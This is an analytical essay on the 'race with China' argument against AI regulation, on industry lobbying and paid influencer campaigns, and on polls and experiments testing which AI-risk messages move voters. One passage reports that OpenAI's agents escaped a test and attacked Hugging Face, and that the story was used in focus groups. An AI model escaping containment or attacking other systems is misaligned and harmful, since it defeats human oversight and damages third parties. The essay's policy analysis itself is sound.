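*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who have argued that regulation could cause America to lose its technological lead. Cruz chairs the Senate's commerce committee, which held a hearing in May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose an arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

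Opponents of regulation who cite the race with China argue that advanced AI will make the leading country richer and stronger in war, and that Chinese developers are close behind. They say that an American law binds only American companies, so Chinese rivals can move ahead while American companies wait for permission. If China then takes the lead, they argue, the law will not even have made AI safer, because the most powerful systems will be Chinese and an authoritarian government will decide how people use them.

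Sacks made the point about one-sided rules in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has since claimed that the real threat to AI safety is any country other than the United States setting the global standard. A person could agree with Geoffrey Hinton about the danger of extinction and still accept this argument, because they would prefer that Americans reach superintelligence first.

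### How it spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and several colleagues, dates American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, called before the Senate over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

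Companies that sell to the armed forces also invoked the race with China. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". But he also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the United States should not try to win by rushing to build superintelligence.

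Opponents of AI safety laws began using the argument regularly in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in every proposal. One proposal was to loosen copyright limits on training data. There is a case for doing so, since Chinese companies may not respect American copyright, but OpenAI invites suspicion by giving the same reason for everything it wants.

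People have also used the race argument to support opposite policies on chip exports. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials feared that whichever country first built artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently. Anthropic wants the restrictions tightened. Nvidia calls them misguided, and Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. For him, winning means that the world uses American technology. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Selling these chips makes sense in a contest for customers but would be odd in a race to superintelligence, because computing power is what China lacks. Speakers who invoke the race seldom say whether they mean the contest for customers or the race to superintelligence.

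### Paid messengers

Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, which planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, it found them mainly through advertisements, in which it asked people to enter their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China". By early March 2026 the advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or a little over a dollar per supporter.

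Some of the ads said Congress must act now, so people who wanted strict rules may have signed up too. The group has never explained what federal standard it wants, and it gives supporters a letter to send to legislators, asking them to remove unnecessary regulations. Public First Action, one of the group's opponents, also chooses its words carefully, presenting itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

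The influencers on X who promoted pro-industry articles seem to have worked through a marketing firm called Urban Legend, which pays per click or sign-up. Model Republic, published by a watchdog group critical of AI companies, identified the campaigns from links that passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and the latest ended on 10 November 2026. One article praised the sale of H200 chips to China as a way to ensure American AI dominance. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

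The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but they don't show who paid. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Nothing comparable ties Nvidia to the posts about its chips, and *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) presents the findings as allegations. Other influencers have been offered money to warn their followers about Chinese AI, so the rivalry with China is evidently used to promote more than one product. This evidence doesn't show whether the race argument is correct, since people can be paid to say true things.

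### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that Americans have misread China's aims. He concludes that the story that China is racing toward superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The evidence comes from what the Chinese government writes and where the money goes. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made countries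 rich without giving world dominance to whichever country had them first. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build general AI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Supporters of the race argument can answer that a rival's plans matter less than its abilities, because plans can change quickly. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Chinese laboratories may be spending less because American export controls keep the best chips from them, in which case their lower spending is weak evidence of what they want. And a government with a secret project would be unlikely to describe it in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues write only that China is not obviously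 racing "at any rate in public", and they cite a news report that people in China have begun to discuss superintelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gives strong evidence against the claim that the Chinese government is racing to reach superintelligence first. The evidence is much weaker against the claim that the United States and China compete for markets and weapons, which they plainly do. But the supposed race to superintelligence is more frightening, and it is what makes a few months' delay seem intolerable.

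The claim that the United States and China are in a race could also come true because Americans act on it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, since they too are told that regulation would make their country fall behind its rival.

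### What rules would cost

A different reply is that American companies are mainly racing each other. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, far more than their Chinese competitors, and the company most likely to overtake one of them next month is another American one. If so, a federal law could help by making them all pause to test their models, so that no company loses customers to the others by pausing alone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 technology employees asked the government for this kind of coordinated slowdown.

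Opponents can reply that the law would still not bind the Chinese companies that make these models. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, the average that Yusuf Mahmood gave Congress, and that China keeps its pace whatever America does. A testing rule that delays each American model by a month, without slowing the research behind it, would leave a lead of about six months. A one-year halt to all development would put America five months behind. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak one to most of the rules its proponents have opposed. SB 1047, for example, would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before release, but not to stop developing them.

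Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether deregulation would help to win the race, leaving aside whether there is one. In Abiri's account, the "Regulation Sacrifice" (giving up safety oversight for speed) is supposed to bring three benefits. The first is a lasting lead, but AI methods spread fast, and the gap in measured performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It makes little sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts a few months.

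This is less decisive than it looks, because if superintelligence would give its first owner lasting power, a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough to secure it. Opponents of regulation can also say that the smaller America's lead is, the less it can delay without losing that lead.

The second promise is that companies innovate faster without rules. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. That overstates the standards' role in creating the two companies. Abiri's stronger evidence is a review of research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. However, a rule that makes factories filter their smoke is not much like one that may make AI laboratories hold back their best product.

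Abiri is most convincing when arguing against the third promise, that deregulation makes a country more secure. Without rules, companies may release models that help terrorists design pathogens, and laboratories may sell DNA without checking what it is for. Some rules would also help America in the race. If China is as good at stealing models as Jeremie and Edouard Harris believe, a law that forced AI laboratories to guard their models would protect the American lead better than another month of unregulated research.

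### What winning would bring

Rendall and colleagues argue that even a country that might win should not want to race. They see three dangers. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also start a war, because governments would have less time to decide in a crisis and might strike before a rival's advantage became permanent. Taiwan, which China claims, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and this makes a crisis more likely. Finally, people could lose control of the AI, and then it would not matter who had finished first.

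The third danger grows with the number of competitors. Each must judge whether its system is safe to release, and everyone is exposed to the decision of the least cautious. Suppose five laboratories each have a dangerous system and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Racing increases the risk by leaving less time for checks and giving each laboratory a reason to hide what it knows. An agreement between two governments would not cover every competitor. A 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

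Leopold Aschenbrenner had already given the best answer in 2024. He argued that the United States should race now to build a comfortable lead, because a country without one can't slow down near the end, when the danger is greatest. The United States could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the plan could work, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce an American dictator. They also doubt that the United States would ever use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has said it wants dominance and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. This last objection is the most damaging, because company heads and officials would have to stop when they were closest to winning,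 on the advice of people whose warnings they had overruled until then.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can fairly ask what the alternative is if China does not slow down. Rendall and colleagues recommend that America work on safety both alone and with China, and think joint research might succeed even if a treaty fails. This advice is sensible if China is not yet racing, but if it is, American restraint would protect the world from American mistakes but not from Chinese ones.

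### The charge against safety advocates

AI risk advocates may have helped build the argument about China that their opponents now use against regulation. Transformer makes this charge in some detail, and against its own interest, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving. When it was called Open Philanthropy, this foundation funded work at RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. WIRED traced the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, several of whom had worked at the Georgetown centre. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford.

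Two influential essays followed in 2024. In one, Dario Amodei proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips to keep up. Authoritarian countries would then have to either become democracies and share the benefits or face a superior army. He credited the strategy to a RAND draft. In the other, Aschenbrenner called for trillion-dollar investment in computing and energy to beat China. His investment firm now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

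Trump's officials kept the goal of beating China in AI but dropped the safety measures that had accompanied it. Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump responded by invoking China. Amodei was in a weak position to object because he had spent two years warning that China could surpass America if it built powerful AI first.

Part of the defence is that Altman and Zuckerberg were already using China to ask for money and freedom from rules in 2017 and 2018, before most of this work began, and Zuckerberg did not need to learn the argument from an Oxford institute. Advocates of chip controls can also say that they wanted a longer lead to allow time for safety, and that they can't be blamed for a later government that wanted the lead but not the extra time for safety. Not everyone who spoke of security encouraged a race, either. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors used the language of deterrence to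 argue against one.

Transformer's evidence is mostly grants, careers and essays, which show that advocates had access to officials but not what the officials would have done without them. The companies would very probably have used the race argument anyway. Some advocates seem to have added the idea that winning might be final. Zuckerberg had warned of falling behind, which a company can recover from. Once officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate forever, almost any delay looks reckless. So the charge is fair against Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who named China as the enemy, but not against the people who signed statements about a danger to all of humanity.

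### An experiment published in 2019

The race argument has clearly impressed officials, but there is less evidence that it influences the public. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran the earliest good test, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report on American attitudes to AI. They surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018 and told all of them that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned each person to read one of three short news articles or none.

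One article quoted a senior national security official and argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

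Only Musk's warning made a clear difference. It lowered agreement with military investment by a reported 27%, but did not clearly raise agreement with cooperation. The unit of this figure is uncertain because Appendix C of the report has no table of the effects. Appendix B shows that Zhang and Dafoe scored a similar question from −2 (total disagreement) to +2 (total agreement), so the 27% is probably 0.27 of a point on such a scale. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving one point toward disagreement. It would be a respectable effect for a short article, but much smaller than losing a quarter of the policy's supporters.

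Nobody knows why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's didn't. Perhaps readers found a living businessman more credible, or the appeal to humanity distracted them from the war. The failure of the call to stay ahead of China is easier to explain, because even the people who read no article had just been told about an arms race. The experiment could therefore measure only what a further argument added. It can't show how people would have answered if they had never heard of the race, and such people would now be hard to find.

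The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who favoured one policy always opposed the other. Among readers of Musk's warning the correlation was −0.12, so a few more of them may have seen a conflict between the two policies. Many Americans in 2018 apparently did not think they had to choose between competing with China and cooperating with it.

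### What Americans say now

Recent polls measure either how much people value American leadership in AI or what they would give up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* cover only leadership. The polling company Change Research, where Swartz works, asked about the trade-off.

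| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 people | How important is it for the United States to be the world leader in AI? (0 = unimportant, 10 = critical to the national interest) | 72% gave 6 or more, including 37% who gave 10 |
| RAND, same survey | How concerned would you be if China became the world leader? (0–10) | 72% gave 6 or more, including 38% who gave 10 |
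| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Would you prefer stricter rules for AI, even if America might cede its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |

The drop from 72% to 43% does not mean that Americans stopped caring about leadership. Someone who gives RAND a 6 might well tell Pew that leadership is "somewhat" important, and including those answers raises Pew's figure to 77%. Pew's results also varied widely by party and age. In its survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30.

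RAND concluded that the public seems to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. Its survey can't show this, because it didn't ask people to compare AI with other priorities. People will say that most good things are important if the pollster doesn't mention what they would have to give up. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. For many of them, leadership may mean good jobs and useful products more than beating a rival.

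Many Americans also think their country is behind China in AI. Pew found that 36% think China is more advanced, 12% think the United States is, 18% think the two are about equal, and 33% are not sure. Estimates based on the models themselves put the United States ahead. If the fear of falling behind were enough to turn people against regulation, it should have done so already.

The race with China has not turned the public against regulation, at least when pollsters ask directly. In the Change Research poll, more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead, though they were less keen than Democrats and independents. A poll by the same company in March 2025 had found a majority for stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz gives neither the percentages nor the exact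 wording for the trade-off, so we can't tell how large the support was or whether the wording favored one answer. In another poll by the company, of 1,741 voters in February 2026, 70% thought that AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. More expected a change for the worse (43%) than for the better (25%). Voters who expect little good from AI may not mind much if another country leads in it.

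The March 2025 poll also found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's development of AI. RAND found that 72% rate American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is proved safe. These figures add up to 136%, so if both are right, at least 36% of Americans hold both views. They may think that safety rules would not slow American companies much, or that America can lead in useful products without racing to superintelligence. Or they may want two things that conflict and have never had to choose between them.

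A forced-choice question shows which option people value more only if they accept that they have to choose. The voters who chose stricter rules in April also answered without the pressure of an election campaign, in which they might see an advertisement about Chinese missiles just before deciding.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Advocates have another reason to wonder about the effect of their warnings. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI would be, from reading satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also asked about the benefits of AI in general and four risks: job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation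 of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

They found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what they had expected. On scales from 1 to 7, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 of a point more support for military AI, after allowing for age, education, attitudes to war and other factors. The effect is small; the equivalent figures were 0.45 for perceived benefit and 0.17 for hawkishness. But the link with risk was fairly consistent across countries, and if anything stronger for the weapon that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

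The result fits the race argument well. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, assume that other countries are building it for war, and conclude that their own army needs it too. If so, a campaign that convinces people that AI is dangerous might also win support for an arms race.

The survey can't show that this happens, because none of its respondents were given a warning. Jungherr and colleagues point out that a high risk score may simply mean that a person thinks AI matters, and such a person might give high scores to both its dangers and its military uses. People who follow the news about wars may also hear more about both. Some respondents may tend to give high scores on any question. That would help explain another surprising result, that people with more confidence in international rules also supported military AI more. But the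 same habit should have affected answers about the morality of autonomous weapons, and there is little sign that it did.

Only an experiment can show what effect warnings have. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the only warning that had an effect reduced support for military AI, and it was about war, not about machines escaping human control.

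## Which messages move the public

Advocates can warn about lost jobs, harm to children, biological weapons, hostile states or extinction, but they seldom have time for all of them. Several groups have studied which warnings work best. Most have asked people which message they find most compelling or which policy they support. A few experiments have measured whether a message changes people's answers, and the results don't always match how people rank the messages.

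### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants AI to become a bigger political issue. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time.

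Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored well, and the three messages on that theme had more similar scores than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly overall and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked it last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

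Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. A parent can, however, easily imagine losing a child who confided in a chatbot. Google searches fit this account. The 2023 statement on extinction produced only a small rise in searches for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked at length with a chatbot.

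*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it made people care more about an abstract and deadly threat. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. They also concede that nobody has tested their psychological explanations directly on messages about AI.

### What a MaxDiff score means

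The simplest way to score a MaxDiff test is to take the number of times people picked a message as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35% |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15% |
| Biological weapons | 15 | 30 | −15% |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35% |

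The scores add up to zero, because everyone who picks a best message must also pick a worst one. Some messages will therefore score above zero and others below, whether all four are excellent or all four are useless. A score also depends on the other messages in the test. If the campaign replaces the extinction message with one about tax forms, and all 100 people pick that as the worst, the message about biological weapons will rise from −15% to at least +15%, even though nobody has become more worried about biological weapons.

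The Seismic test was much larger than this example. Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times, so chance had little effect on the ranking. But each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what an advocate could say about it. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average rises to zero without it. Better writing might have helped the extinction messages too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

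They conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test can't show this, because it ranks messages against each other, and the lowest-ranked message may still change many minds. In the polls they cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in their own five-country survey are concerned about its effect on jobs. So people seem about equally worried about the two when they don't have to choose between them.

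Another reason for caution is that ratings of a political text's quality do not necessarily match how persuasive it is, according to earlier research cited in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Participants in the Seismic test also did not have to sign or send anything. Findings from the foundation's focus groups pose a problem for a campaign that wants to lead with jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

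Trippenbach and colleagues still care about extinction. They hope that anger about present harms will produce laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their hope is more plausible for anger about harm to children than for anger about lost jobs, since a government can respond to unemployment by paying for retraining without inspecting an AI model. Nate Soares, who wants advocates to name the worst outcome, could fairly object that people campaigning for audits should say what the auditors are meant to prevent.

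### A story in place of company heads

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. The script began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and finished with proposals for regulation.

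In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the proposed policies, including government tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaign for those policies alone may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

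For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious rewrote the script, replacing the three company heads with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to participants.

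The result is believable, but there is little evidence for it. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and focus groups are usually small. The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Just removing the company heads may have helped with conservatives. News coverage is a less likely explanation for the change, since few participants had heard about the attack.

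In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters judged quotations from Altman and other public figures without seeing their names. This is a good way to compare what the speakers say, but it can't show how much a speaker's name helps or hurts a message. To measure that, researchers would have to attribute the same words to different speakers at random.

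Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they mistrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A few conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Hardly anyone believed the optimistic script Engagious also tested, with its claims about longer lives, more food and an endlessly patient tutor for every child. Real opponents of regulation could drop the claims that fail, as Engagious dropped the company heads.

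The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Seismic test asked people to judge short messages about extinction nine months before the Hugging Face attack, while Engagious gave people a real case first. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people ignore dangers they can't connect to anything familiar, a true story about escaped AI agents should help them pay attention. It is unclear whether extinction would still come last in a MaxDiff test today.

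### Why 78% is not better than 59%

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The questions differ too much to conclude from these figures that national security is a weak argument. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

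| Proposal | Format | Objections in the question? | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national security risks | Support or oppose | Yes | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | Yes | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Required instead of voluntary review | Choice of two | No | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | Choice of two | No | 78% | 82% | 77% |

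The question about national security testing included critics' fears of too much government influence over private companies and slower American AI development. The question that produced 78% included no such criticism. Voters had to choose between safety standards and a policy under which AI companies would face no additional rules and users would be solely responsible for crimes. Someone who dislikes both options might well choose the standards. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this one only described the two policies.

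The standards in that question would also stop AI from helping to create biological weapons and from evading human control. That question is therefore partly about security too, so the two figures can't show how a security frame compares with any other.

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the survey offered voters a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose it over no regulation and 21% chose it over mandatory standards, although the ban was described in almost the same words both times. An advocate of a ban and an advocate of standards could each quote this survey accurately and give listeners opposite impressions.

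National security testing drew support from 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, which suggests that the security argument appeals more to Republicans. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes only 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. After accounting for the survey's weighting, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so a 9-point gap could be due to chance. Republican support was also higher for export controls, by 11 points, and for cybersecurity rules for AI companies, by 6, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

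An important exception to this pattern was a question that asked whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks. Here 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the reviews. Democrats evidently don't mind security language itself. They may have been less supportive of national security testing because that question said the federal government was already working on it with AI companies, and 94% of the Democrats surveyed disapproved of President Trump.

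Trump's name probably has the opposite effect on Republicans. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported testing AI for national security risks. The question described the tests as a plan that Trump was considering and mentioned no objections. Support was 12 points higher than among Republicans in an AI Policy Institute poll a month later, although both polls used the words "national security".

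Agree-or-disagree questions got the highest figures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. This is much higher than 59%, but it doesn't show that loss of control is the better argument, because the statement combines two claims and offers no opposing view, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads out.

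For a clean comparison, the institute could have asked a random half of its sample about tests for national security risks and the other half about tests for loss of control, with every other word the same. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar method called a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature matters. On average, people in seven countries preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or at work. But these results are about the contents of a policy, and an advocate also needs to know how to argue for it.

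### What experiments have found

In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 people to read a mock news article about the benefits of AI, one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

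The article about risks changed readers' views more than the article about benefits did, at least straight after reading. It lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 of a point and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, equivalent to about one reader in five moving up by a single point. The article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 but had no clear effect on support for regulation.

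The article about risks covered several dangers, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. If careful readers already held different views about AI than skimmers did, part of the measured effect may come from that difference.

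*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Perhaps a specific promise is harder to dismiss than a general article about a better life.

Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, tested fearful and hopeful messages about extinction. The fearful message did most to make people see a risk. Both messages increased support for regulation compared with no message, but the hopeful one increased it more, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. These increases are hard to reconcile with the Seismic paper's view that talk of death makes most people defensive, though answering a few survey questions is much easier than the sustained activism that Trippenbach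 and colleagues have in mind.

The largest of these experiments is about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read no statement, and the others read one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

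Among people who read no statement, 64% said they wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Readers of the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention lost jobs when they explained their answer.

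Battiston and colleagues tested whether optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements about AI changed people's willingness to sign one of three petitions, which were also optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of them. The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign a petition by 3.0 percentage points, and the balanced one reduced it by 3.5. Only the results for the optimistic and balanced statements support the study's subtitle, which says that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

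This directly tests what the Seismic study could only ask people about. Jobs won the MaxDiff test, which was meant to find messages that would get people to sign petitions and contact politicians. But when people in three countries read a real argument about jobs and then saw real petitions, the argument did not make them more willing to sign. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Seismic messages were shorter, did not come from a politician and were tested a year later, only on Americans. Still, anyone planning a campaign around jobs should take the result seriously.

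Stated willingness is a poor guide to action. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions once, within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. If those respondents were evenly divided among the four groups, with about 750 in each, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 5 points. The second survey could have missed a small remaining effect, but most of the original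 6.7-point effect had probably disappeared.

They point out that the effects of reminding people of an issue tend to fade faster than the effects of giving them new information. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. Politicians and advocates repeat their messages because the effects fade, but no experiment on AI has yet measured what months of repetition would do.

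A lasting change in belief might not be enough either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction was likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely, which is hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI. An advocate who persuades people that AI could kill everyone will apparently still have to persuade them to care about it more than about prices.

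### Whether extinction stories distract

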